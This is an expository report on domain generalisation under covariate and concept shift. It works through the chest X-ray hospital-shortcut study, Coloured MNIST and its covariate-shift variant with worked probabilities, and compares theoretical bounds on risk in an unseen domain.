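# Domain generalisation under covariate shift and concept shift

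## What are domain generalisation, covariate shift and concept shift?

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on labelled data from several distributions so that it also works on another distribution, from which no labelled data are available. The distributions may be photographs and paintings of the same objects, tissue slides from different laboratories, or the patients of different hospitals. Research concentrates on two kinds of difference between distributions. Under covariate shift, the inputs in the new distribution look different or occur in different proportions. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label differs, so the same input may have a different label.

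Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained a neural network on images from the first two and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

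Much of the gap probably came from a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule based only on where an image was taken already scores 0.861 on the mixture. Another network identified the correct institution for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. An institution's visual signature is therefore a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but does not predict it in the same way, or at all, elsewhere. The researchers also drew some training sets in which both institutions had the same rate of pneumonia and others in which the rates differed about tenfold. Training on the unequal sets raised the score on new images from the same two institutions, but not on images from Indiana.

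The network still ranked Indiana's patients (0.815) about as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH). At Indiana it lost the advantage it had gained from telling the training hospitals apart. The Indiana score also has a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885), because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

Some models perform almost as well on data from a new source. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, a model trained at one hospital did about as well at a second hospital as in ordinary cross-validation, although training at the second and testing at the first gave worse results. In *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection*, an X-ray model trained on one public collection scored an AUC of 0.813 on another, compared with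 0.831 for a model trained on that second collection.

### Domains, risk and pooled training

X is the input (the X-ray) and Y is the label (pneumonia or not). A domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y), which determines how often each input occurs and with which labels. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, warn that usage varies and that many authors call a domain a "task". Seen domains supply the labelled training data. Here, the seen domains are NIH and Mount Sinai, and the unseen domain is Indiana.

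The risk of a classifier h in a domain D is its average loss there. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, the risk is simply the error rate:

R_D(h) = P_D(h(X) ≠ Y)

The Bayes classifier of D is the classifier with the lowest possible risk in D. For each input x it picks the most probable label, the k that maximises P_D(Y = k | X = x). Its risk is usually above zero, since two patients with identical X-rays can differ in whether they have pneumonia.

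Nobody knows P(X, Y) itself, so training works from samples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) searches the functions that a model can express for the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Pooled ERM does this on the merged data of all seen domains and ignores which example came from where. For N seen domains with nᵢ examples each, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, write it as the choice of h that minimises

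(1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ℓ(h(xᵢⱼ), yᵢⱼ)

where ℓ is the loss. This version gives every domain equal weight. Tipping all the examples into one pile would instead let NIH, with its 112,120 images, count for more than Mount Sinai with 42,396. Either way, the jointly trained pneumonia network is an instance of pooled ERM, and pooled ERM is the baseline that every special method for domain generalisation has to beat.

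Researchers define success in an unseen domain in more than one way. Zhu and colleagues treat the new domain as a random draw from the same source as the seen ones and aim for a low expected risk. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, aim for a low risk in the worst domain of a family. Both definitions need some restriction on what the new domain can be. Robey and colleagues point out that generalising to arbitrary domains is impossible, because for any classifier there is some domain in which the labels are the reverse of its answers.

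### Two ways to take a domain apart

Any joint distribution factors into the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the label given the input:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

Covariate shift is a difference in P(X) between domains. In the strict sense, P(Y|X) also has to stay the same. Concept shift is a difference in P(Y|X), which Zhu and colleagues study as posterior drift.

Flow cytometry is a fairly clean example of covariate shift. The instrument measures physical and chemical attributes of single blood cells, and an expert then labels each cell, for example as a lymphocyte (a type of white blood cell) or not. If each patient is a domain, the attributes vary between domains for biological and technical reasons, but Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) observe in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* that the cell type remains a largely stable function of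 the attributes. An example of concept shift is a group of annotators who judge whether sentences are offensive, with each annotator as a domain. If they all read the same sentences, P(X) is the same across domains, but they may still disagree about the labels.

The same joint distribution also factors the other way round:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, is a difference in P(Y), the class frequencies. Class-conditional shift is a difference in P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) base the choice of factorisation on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. In credit card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines the label, which suits P(X)P(Y|X). In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the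 symptoms, which suits P(Y)P(X|Y).

These are two descriptions of one distribution, so a change that looks simple in one can look complicated in the other. Suppose that a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, in every hospital. Only the rate of pneumonia differs: 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana, the real figures. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability

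0.342 × 0.8 / (0.342 × 0.8 + 0.658 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

at Mount Sinai, and with probability 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099) ≈ 0.07 in Indiana. The best answer flips from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", although the disease looks exactly the same in both places. The shadow itself also becomes rarer, falling from 34% of images to 11%. Pure label shift has therefore produced a difference in P(X) and a difference in P(Y|X) together.

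Papers define these terms differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X) when the input causes the label, and for a change in P(X|Y) when the label causes the input. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint covariate-alignment and concept-alignment*, mention the P(X|Y) usage in a footnote and set it aside, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines concept shift as a change in both conditionals. In this report, concept shift always means a change in P(Y|X). Definitions of "covariate shift" have also contradicted each other. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one, by Cieslak and Chawla, that requires P(Y|X) to change.

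They wrote their paper because of this confusion. They trace the term "dataset shift", which covers any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use, to the edited volume *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009). Other authors had used the terms "concept drift", "changing environments" or "fractures between data" for much the same thing.

### Why each shift hurts

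Under strict covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, so the Bayes-optimal prediction for each input does too. A model that had learned the optimal prediction for every possible input would do worse in a new domain only if that domain contained more inherently ambiguous cases. *Shift Happens* (2021) accordingly limits the danger to classifiers that are not Bayes-optimal, which in practice means nearly all of them.

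Models fall short under covariate shift for two reasons. First, inputs that are rare in the seen domains, and so give the model few training examples, may be common in the unseen one. Second, the model may be unable to express the true relation between X and Y, which Muandet and colleagues call model misspecification. Training then produces an approximation that is most accurate where the training inputs are dense. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve can be accurate over the range that holds most of the data and far off outside it. If the inputs shift out of that range, the error rises even though the curve has not changed.

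Covariate shift can change a model's error rate by changing how common each kind of input is. *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* (2022) gives an example in which a feature has two values, and the first covers 90% of the seen domain and 10% of the unseen one. If a model errs on 2% of inputs with the first value and 30% of those with the second, its error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% in the seen domain and 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2% in the unseen one. The model and the right answer to each input are the same in both domains. More training examples with the second value would have reduced the rise in error if the model had seen too few of them, but not if those inputs are inherently ambiguous.

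Concept shift, by contrast, can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If an input x has label 1 with probability 0.9 in the seen domains, the Bayes classifier predicts 1 and is wrong 10% of the time. If that probability is 0.2 in the unseen domain, the same prediction is wrong 80% of the time. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which every probability p becomes 1 − p. More data from the seen domains cannot fix this, because it only supports the original prediction.

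Milder concept shift may leave the best prediction unchanged. If P(Y=1|X=x) falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the best prediction at x is still 1, but even the best classifier's error there rises from 10% to 40%. Two domains can therefore differ in P(Y|X) and still have the same Bayes classifier. Only a difference in Bayes classifiers makes one domain's best classifier a poor choice in another.

### Features and classifier

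Most methods in the field split the model into a representation f, which turns the input into features Z = f(X), and a classifier g, which turns the features into a label, so that h(x) = g(f(x)). In a neural network, f is usually everything up to the last layer. Zech and colleagues, for instance, added a 15-unit layer to their network to make it easier to extract a compact set of features.

Covariate shift and concept shift have counterparts at this level, a difference in P(Z) and a difference in P(Y|Z) respectively. Both depend on f, which makes the problem look tractable. We cannot change the hospitals, but we can try to train an f that discards the visual features that identify a hospital and keeps information about the state of the lungs.

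Dropping information can create concept shift. If f maps every image to the same constant, P(Z) is identical in all domains, so there is no covariate shift. But P(Y|Z) then equals P(Y), which differs between domains with different disease rates, even if they have the same P(Y|X).

### How the problem differs from its neighbours

Ordinary testing holds back part of the data and measures the error on it. Zech and colleagues did this carefully, holding out 20% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients, and obtained the 0.931. Such a test estimates the risk in the seen domains but not in others. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* argues that developers of chest X-ray models often run only this kind of test and so overlook poor performance elsewhere.

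Domain adaptation is more closely related to domain generalisation, but its target domain is known and fixed, and data from that domain, usually without labels, are available during training. A developer who wanted a model for Indiana would collect unlabelled Indiana X-rays and train with them. Muandet and colleagues note that the developer would have to repeat this process for every new domain, which is slow when each patient is a separate domain. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the main difference is how success is measured. Domain adaptation seeks a low risk in one given domain, whereas domain generalisation seeks a single predictor for any future domain, with risk averaged over the draw of both the domain and the example.

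The boundary has never been quite sharp. Blanchard, Lee and Scott first posed the problem in 2011, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, where they called it "learning marginal predictors" and posed it for flow cytometry. Their predictor also used the new patient's unlabelled cells, but without retraining. Muandet and colleagues coined the name "domain generalisation" in 2013. According to Zhu and colleagues, most later work predicts from the single input alone.

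The 2011 formulation by Blanchard and colleagues allowed P(X) and P(Y|X) to differ at the same time. A year later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that combination aside as rare and, for the time being, "impossible to solve". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Blanchard and colleagues assumed that all patients come from one common source, so past patients carry some information about how a new one will differ. If both factors changed arbitrarily, past patients would carry no such information.

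## What happens when both shifts occur at once?

Coloured MNIST, one of the field's standard test sets, contains a simultaneous change in P(X) and P(Y|X), which Moreno-Torres and colleagues regarded as rare. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built it from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose its probabilities, so we can work out by hand how each shift affects a classifier.

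### Coloured MNIST in numbers

The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high digits (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues prepare each image in three steps:

1. They give it the label 0 for a low digit and 1 for a high digit.
2. They flip this label with probability 25%. The result is the final label Y.
3. They colour the image red if Y is 1 and green if Y is 0, but swap the colours with a probability that depends on the domain. It is 10% and 20% in the two seen domains and 90% in the unseen one.

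The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour, the spurious feature, agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two seen domains, but only 10% in the unseen one. A classifier that uses only colour scores 85% on the pooled seen data and 10% on the unseen domain, while one that uses only shape scores 75% throughout.

To see what happens to P(X) and P(Y|X), it helps to follow *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) and reduce each image to two bits, the digit group and the colour. Let c be the probability that colour matches the label. Shape and colour agree with each other if both match the label or if neither does:

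P(shape and colour agree) = 0.75c + 0.25(1 − c)

This gives 70% and 65% in the seen domains and 30% in the unseen one, so there is covariate shift. Combinations that were in the minority during training, such as a green 7, make up most of the unseen domain.

When shape and colour agree, the label matches them with probability 0.75c / (0.75c + 0.25(1 − c)). That is 96% and 92% in the seen domains and 25% in the unseen one, so there is concept shift too. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, work out the case in which shape and colour disagree, which gives the last row here:

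| | Seen domain 1 | Seen domain 2 | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour matches the label | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape and colour agree | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| Label matches both, when they agree | 96% | 92% | 25% |
| Label matches the shape, when they disagree | 25% | 43% | 96% |

In both seen domains, the best guess is always the label that colour suggests, even when shape suggests the other one. The colour classifier is therefore the Bayes classifier in both, and comparing their Bayes classifiers alone would show no difference. The only sign that colour is unreliable is that it matches the label 90% of the time in one seen domain and 80% in the other. In the unseen domain, the Bayes classifier always predicts the opposite of what colour suggests.

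The two shifts do very unequal damage. On the pooled seen data, the colour classifier is right on 94.4% of the images in which shape and colour agree and on 65.4% of the others. If only P(X) changed to that of the unseen domain, its accuracy would fall from 85% to

0.30 × 94.4% + 0.70 × 65.4% ≈ 74%

If only P(Y|X) changed, the classifier would be right on 25% of the agreeing images and 3.6% of the others, and its accuracy would fall to

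0.675 × 25% + 0.325 × 3.6% ≈ 18%

With both changes it is 10%. So most of the loss comes from concept shift, although the domains where only one factor changes are hypothetical. In the actual data, a single number, c, changes both factors.

The other factorisation, P(Y)P(X|Y), gives a simpler description. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the class frequencies and the distribution of digit shapes are identical in all three domains. Only the way colour depends on the label changes. Robey and colleagues classify Coloured MNIST as concept shift for the related reason that the label helps to cause the image. This classification is correct, but it leaves out the change in P(X).

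Real networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with pooled ERM, and it scored 87.4% on the seen domains and 17.1% on the unseen one. Since even the best classifier would average only 85% on new images from the seen domains, the network had probably memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. It also seems to have used shape to some extent, or it would have scored closer to 10% on the unseen domain. A network they trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% on the seen domains and 73.0% on the unseen one.

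### The type of shift depends on the features

All of this describes the input, with both shape and colour present. A representation Z that keeps only part of that information can have a different kind of shift, or none:

| Features Z | P(Z) across the domains | P(Y\|Z) across the domains |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | Changes | Changes |
| Colour only | Same (half red, half green) | Changes (colour matches the label 90%, 80%, 10%) |
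| Shape only | Same | Same (shape matches the label 75%) |
| Whether shape and colour agree | Changes (70%, 65%, 30%) | Same (either label is equally likely) |

(The table treats the two labels as equally common, which is very nearly true.)

Colour has the same frequencies in every domain, so a method that only matched P(Z) across the seen domains would not exclude it. Pooled ERM would select colour over shape, because colour is 85% accurate and shape is 75% accurate. The feature in the last row has covariate shift and no concept shift, but it is useless for prediction, so shape is the only feature that is both stable and informative.

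Checking features one at a time can also mislead. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues built a "confounded" variant in which colour depends on whether step 2 flipped the label, instead of on the label itself. In the seen domains, most images with one of the two colours (the "marking colour") have flipped labels. High and low digits are flipped equally often, so colour alone carries no information about the label in any domain. Considered alone, colour therefore shows pure covariate shift, with the marking colour covering 30% and 35% of images in the seen domains and 70% in the unseen one. Combined with shape, however, colour helps predict the label, because it is related to whether the label matches the shape. Among images with the marking colour, the label contradicts the shape 75% and 57% of the time in the seen domains, but only 4% of the time in the unseen one. A classifier that uses this relationship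 scores 85% in the seen domains and 10% in the unseen one, the same as the colour classifier in the original data. With 60,000 training images, pooled ERM had an error of about 68% on the unseen domain.

Discarding colour removes both shifts in Coloured MNIST, but not in a variant described in *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024). In the variant, the label flips with probability 5% for the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 and 25% for the rest, and a second version redistributes the images among the domains to add covariate shift. Even a classifier that identifies every digit correctly makes more errors in a domain with more of the digits with noisier labels, although the relationship between digit and label is the same in every domain.

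When both shifts occur at once, methods that treat a difference in error between domains as a sign of a spurious feature can perform worse. VREx, for example, penalises differences in risk between the seen domains. In the experiments in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, its performance dropped significantly with covariate shift. The paper attributes this to the penalty, which was larger for the stable classifier than for the spurious one.

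### A version with covariate shift only

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues also built covariate-shift Coloured MNIST (CS-CMNIST), in which P(Y|X) stays fixed and the label is the true digit group, without random flips. They colour each digit at random, then keep images whose colour matches the label with probability 90% and 80% in the seen domains and 10% in the unseen one. For images whose colour does not match, the probabilities are 10%, 20% and 90%. Colour therefore matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the remaining images, as in the original Coloured MNIST.

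The colour classifier still scores 85% on the pooled seen data and 10% on the unseen domain, but the shape classifier now scores 100% in every domain. P(X) changes more than in the original because shape and colour agree in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three domains. P(Y|X) does not change because a 7 has the label 1 whether it is red or green.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on both data sets with pooled ERM and varied the number of training images. These are its error rates on the unseen domain:

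| Training images | CS-CMNIST | Original Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| 5,000 | 23.9% | 75.2% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 74.7% |
| 30,000 | 9.9% | 69.9% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 72.0% |

More data nearly solves the covariate-shift version, CS-CMNIST, but barely helps with the original. The likely reason is the labels on images whose shape and colour conflict. In CS-CMNIST, these images make up 15% of the pooled seen data (about 150 images in 1,000, or 9,000 in 60,000), and their labels always follow the shape. In the original, they make up 32.5%, but the label follows the colour in about 65% of them, so collecting more of them only strengthens the evidence for using colour.

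Ahuja, Wang and colleagues also prove that pooled ERM finds the right predictor under covariate shift if it has enough data. Halving the permitted excess risk quadruples the number of examples their guarantee requires. The proof assumes that the model can express the true function and that the same inputs are possible in every domain.

The second assumption matters because a classifier can get every seen image right and still depend on colour. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simplified CS-CMNIST, in which shape and colour are each 0 or 1. A classifier that adds 1 × shape and 0.8 × colour, and answers 1 if the sum exceeds 0.9, is correct for all four combinations. But if a new domain contained a colour with the value 2, a low digit (shape 0) in that colour would score 1.6 and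 get the wrong label.

It would be natural to think that CS-CMNIST avoids concept shift because Ahuja, Wang and colleagues select images instead of painting them according to the label. The absence of label noise is what matters. Suppose that a high digit has the label 1 with probability q, and that they keep a pair with a non-matching colour with probability ψ. For a high digit in the non-matching colour, their formula amounts to

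P(Y = 1 | X) = qψ / (qψ + (1 − q)(1 − ψ))

With q = 1, images whose colour and shape suggest different labels always have the label their shape suggests, in every domain. With q = 0.75, this is true of 25%, 43% and 96% of them in the three domains, as in the original Coloured MNIST. Selecting images and painting them produce the same distribution once the labels are equally noisy. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues call shape "fully informative" in CS-CMNIST, because colour adds nothing about the label once the shape is known, and "partially informative" in the original dataset.

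This distinction gives some guidance on real data. If people label photographs by looking at them, the label is close to a function of the image, and Arjovsky and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to be fairly stable. They expect less stability when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a model predicts the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray. Human labelling doesn't guarantee stability, however, because people may rely on the background when the object is blurred, as Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues note. The background then carries information about the label that the object does not.

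### Two diagnoses of the same data

Nguyen and colleagues disagree with the name of CS-CMNIST. They write that the dataset has both covariate shift and concept shift by construction, and that the original Coloured MNIST has concept shift but not covariate shift.

Much of the conflict arises because one group analyses the images and the other analyses the representation. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues calculate P(Y|X) for the coloured image, where there is no concept shift. Nguyen and colleagues build their theory on the representation Z, where there can be. If Z is colour alone, P(Y|Z) reverses in CS-CMNIST just as it does in the original. Other features have both shifts, such as one that equals 1 for a red high digit and 0 for everything else. It equals 1 in 45%, 40% and 5% of the images, and among the remaining images the label is 1 in 9%, 17% and 47% of cases. A network that blends shape and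 colour could easily learn features like this, so its representation can have both shifts even though the images do not.

The claim about the original Coloured MNIST is harder to defend. P(X) clearly changes at the level of the input. Moving to Z does not help in the two-class versions, where the domains of each data set differ in P(X) only through how often shape and colour agree. The frequencies of any feature computed from shape and colour therefore change in both data sets or in neither. Covariate shift therefore cannot be what distinguishes CS-CMNIST from the original, which weakens Nguyen and colleagues' explanation for why their joint methods gain much more on CS-CMNIST. Its noise-free labels seem a better explanation.

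Nguyen and colleagues also use a different version of CS-CMNIST, with ten classes and ten colours. Their selection rule appears to be reversed. As printed, it would make the colour match the digit in about 1% of images in the first seen domain and 50% in the unseen one, but they describe the correlation as strong in the seen domains and weak in the unseen one. In their experiments, pooled ERM reaches 60.3% accuracy on the unseen domain, compared with almost 92% in the two-class version with 60,000 training images. The networks also differ, so "CS-CMNIST" scores from different papers may not be comparable.

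## What limits the risk in an unseen domain?

Outside constructed data sets such as Coloured MNIST, nobody knows the unseen distribution. Theorists therefore look for an upper bound, an inequality that limits a classifier's risk in the unseen domain to its risk in a seen domain plus a measure of how much the two domains differ. If these quantities are all small, the unseen risk must be small too, which suggests that a training method should try to reduce them.

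### A bound with three terms

Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound on the unseen-domain risk for one seen and one unseen domain. They fix a representation f, whose features z = f(x) have the distribution p_s(z) in the seen domain and p_u(z) in the unseen one. The Bayes classifier on these features, which they call the "optimal labelling function", is l_s in the seen domain and l_u in the unseen one.

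The risk of a classifier g is the average loss d between its answers and the labels that such a function assigns:

ε_s(g, l_s) = ∫ p_s(z) d(g(z), l_s(z)) dz

The unseen risk ε_u(g, l_u) has the same form, with p_u and l_u. The proof also needs a hybrid, ε_s(g, l_u), which is the risk g would have if the features came from the seen domain and the labels from the unseen one. Adding and subtracting the hybrid and the seen risk gives an identity:

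ε_u(g, l_u) = ε_s(g, l_s) + [ε_u(g, l_u) − ε_s(g, l_u)] + [ε_s(g, l_u) − ε_s(g, l_s)]

Inside the left-hand bracket, the labels stay the same and only the distribution of the features changes. Since the loss is never negative, replacing p_u − p_s with its absolute value can only make the result larger:

ε_u(g, l_u) − ε_s(g, l_u) ≤ ∫ |p_u(z) − p_s(z)| d(g(z), l_u(z)) dz

Inside the right-hand bracket, the distribution stays the same and only the labels change. Here the proof uses the triangle inequality, d(g, l_u) ≤ d(g, l_s) + d(l_s, l_u), which makes a detour through l_s at least as long as the direct route:

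ε_s(g, l_u) − ε_s(g, l_s) ≤ ∫ p_s(z) d(l_u(z), l_s(z)) dz

Putting the pieces together gives the theorem:

ε_u(g, l_u) ≤ ε_s(g, l_s) + ∫ |p_u(z) − p_s(z)| d(g(z), l_u(z)) dz + ∫ p_s(z) d(l_u(z), l_s(z)) dz

The integral with |p_u − p_s| is the covariate term, and the one that compares l_u with l_s is the concept term.

The theorem requires a loss that is non-negative and symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The 0–1 loss and absolute error meet these conditions. Squared error violates the triangle inequality, because the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural networks, is not symmetric. The theorem can therefore bound how often a network is wrong, but not its cross-entropy loss.

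### The bound on two points

Suppose Z can only be 0 or 1, so the integrals become sums over two points, and the loss is 0–1. In the seen domain, 90% of inputs have Z = 0 and the label 0, and 10% have Z = 1 and the label 1. The unseen domain may reverse the proportions (covariate shift), the labels (concept shift) or both.

| Reversed in the unseen domain | Classifier g | Seen risk | Covariate term | Concept term | Bound | True unseen risk |
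|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions | Always 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Labels | Seen labels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | Always 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | Seen labels | 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |

The bound equals the true risk in two examples. In the first, only the proportions change, and a classifier that always answers 0 is wrong exactly when Z = 1. The weight of that point rises by 0.8, so the risk also rises by 0.8. In the second, only the labels change, and a classifier that reproduces the seen labels goes from always right to always wrong.

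With both changes, the classifier that always answers 0 is as good as before. Its mistakes move from Z = 1 to Z = 0, but Z = 0 is now the rare value. In the identity from the proof, the numbers are

0.1 + (0.1 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.1

so the shifts cancel exactly. The proof then turns −0.8 into 0.8 and raises the other 0.8 to 1, which gives 1.9. That value excludes nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

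The last two rows concern the same pair of domains, but one classifier loses no accuracy while the other gets everything wrong. So no measure of the domains alone could predict how a given classifier will perform. A bound only sets an upper limit on its risk.

### Which risk does the bound limit?

In this theorem, risk means disagreement with the best labelling function, whereas an ordinary error rate counts disagreement with the actual labels. For example, in Coloured MNIST with shape as the only feature, the best labelling function follows the shape in every domain. A classifier that does the same has zero risk, and the bound is also zero, but 25% of its answers are wrong.

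The gap is more serious when the representation discards information, as a constant f does. A classifier must then give every chest X-ray the same answer. The best answer is "no pneumonia" both in Indiana and at Mount Sinai, because most images in both places show no pneumonia. With Indiana as the seen domain and Mount Sinai as the unseen one, all three terms are zero for this classifier, but it misses every case of pneumonia and has an error rate of 34.2% at Mount Sinai.

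For the 0–1 loss, another use of the triangle inequality supplies what is missing:

P_u(g(Z) ≠ Y) ≤ ε_u(g, l_u) + P_u(l_u(Z) ≠ Y)

The extra term is the error of the best possible classifier on these features in the unseen domain. It is large whenever f has discarded useful information. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) raises the related, more general objection that the usual theoretical results on invariant features hold for a fixed representation and do not account for information lost in producing it.

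Nguyen and colleagues allow stochastic classifiers. If the two hospitals' labelling functions return the probability of pneumonia, their values are 0.010 and 0.342. With the absolute difference as the loss, the concept term is then 0.332 instead of zero.

To show which training methods their theorem supports, Nguyen and colleagues also derive a simpler and looser version:

ε_u(g, l_u) ≤ ε_s(g, l_s) + Δ₁ ∫ d(g(z), l_u(z)) dz + Δ₂

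Δ₁ is the largest value of |p_s(z) − p_u(z)| over all z, and Δ₂ is the largest mismatch between l_u and l_s. Reducing Δ₁ is covariate alignment, and reducing Δ₂ is concept alignment. The integral is finite if the loss is bounded and the features stay within a closed, bounded region. Δ₁ means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the features. Doubling a one-dimensional feature halves both densities and therefore Δ₁, but it also doubles the integral, so the bound does not change.

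Nobody can compute Δ₁ or Δ₂ during training, because both involve the unseen domain. Nguyen and colleagues instead reduce the corresponding differences among the seen domains. *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* calls this substitution a proxy, and the theorem does not justify it.

### The joint error in earlier bounds

Nguyen and colleagues adapted their result from domain adaptation, where the first bound of this type came from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). A fuller version followed from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. With "seen" and "unseen" in place of their "source" and "target", it is

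R_u(h) ≤ R_s(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P_s, P_u) + λ

Here H is the class of classifiers from which training can choose. The joint error λ is the lowest total that any single classifier in the class can reach in the two domains:

λ = min over h in H of [R_s(h) + R_u(h)]

The divergence d_HΔH builds on a simpler quantity, the H-divergence. The region where a classifier outputs 1 may have a different probability in each domain. The H-divergence is twice the largest such difference over all classifiers in H, so it lies between 0 and 2. Differences between the domains that no classifier in H can detect do not affect it.

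Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the H-divergence between two domains without any task labels. The method labels each example 0 or 1 according to its domain, then trains a classifier from the hypothesis class H to predict that label. The estimate is 2(1 − e₀ − e₁), where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates on the two domains for the classifier in H that minimises their sum. It ranges from 0, when the best classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, when it makes no errors. Finding the best classifier exactly is usually intractable, so in practice researchers use an ordinary trained classifier instead.

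The H-divergence between NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays is close to its maximum of 2 for any hypothesis class that includes the network Zech and colleagues used to tell the two hospitals' images apart.

The bound replaces H with HΔH, the collection of regions where two classifiers from H disagree. If H contains a classifier that always outputs 0, HΔH includes all the original regions, so the divergence is at least as large as before. For the two hospitals, half the divergence is then close to 1, and the bound rules out almost no value of the risk.

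Disagreement regions matter because of how the proof works. Let h* be the classifier that attains λ, and write R(h, h*) for how often h and h* disagree. Then

R_u(h) ≤ R_u(h*) + R_u(h, h*)
≤ R_u(h*) + R_s(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH
≤ R_u(h*) + R_s(h) + R_s(h*) + ½ d_HΔH

and the two errors of h* add up to λ. The triangle inequality justifies the first and last lines. Moving from the unseen to the seen domain in the middle line changes the rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence. The reasoning resembles that of Nguyen and colleagues, except that the detour runs through one classifier that suits both domains instead of through the labelling functions.

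With finite samples, the bound also includes a term for sampling error. This term depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on nine features, the VC dimension is 10. With 10,000 unlabelled examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues adds about 0.57 to the bound.

In the two-point example, let H contain all four possible classifiers. The older bound is again exact when only the input distribution or only the labels change. When both are reversed, λ is 0.2, because the classifier that always answers 0 has an error of 0.1 in each domain. The older bound for this classifier is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.1, compared with 1.9 from the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues. For the classifier that reproduces the seen labels, the older bound is 1, which equals its error in the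 unseen domain.

λ does not measure concept shift alone. If H contained only "always 0" and "always 1", λ would be 1 when only the proportions are reversed, even though each input has the same label in both domains. Noisy labels also raise λ. Because λ depends on the representation, changing f to bring the feature distributions together can increase it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this happens.

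Nguyen and colleagues object that methods based on this bound ignore λ, because the half of it that depends on the unseen domain can't be estimated during training. They make the same objection to a later domain generalisation bound by Lyu and colleagues, whose third term is a constant that neither f nor g can change. Nguyen and colleagues' own concept term has a counterpart between seen domains, which training can reduce by finding a representation on which one classifier is best for all of them. But the term itself contains l_u, so it can't be estimated for the unseen domain either.

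### Comparing the labelling functions directly

Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the difference between the labelling functions. Their functions f_s and f_u give the probability of label 1, and the bound is

R_u(h) ≤ R_s(h) + d(P_s, P_u) + min{ E_s|f_s − f_u|, E_u|f_s − f_u| }

The divergence d again compares the probability of disagreement regions, but without the factor of 2. The last term is the average difference between f_s and f_u over either the seen inputs or the unseen inputs, whichever is smaller. This term is zero under strict covariate shift.

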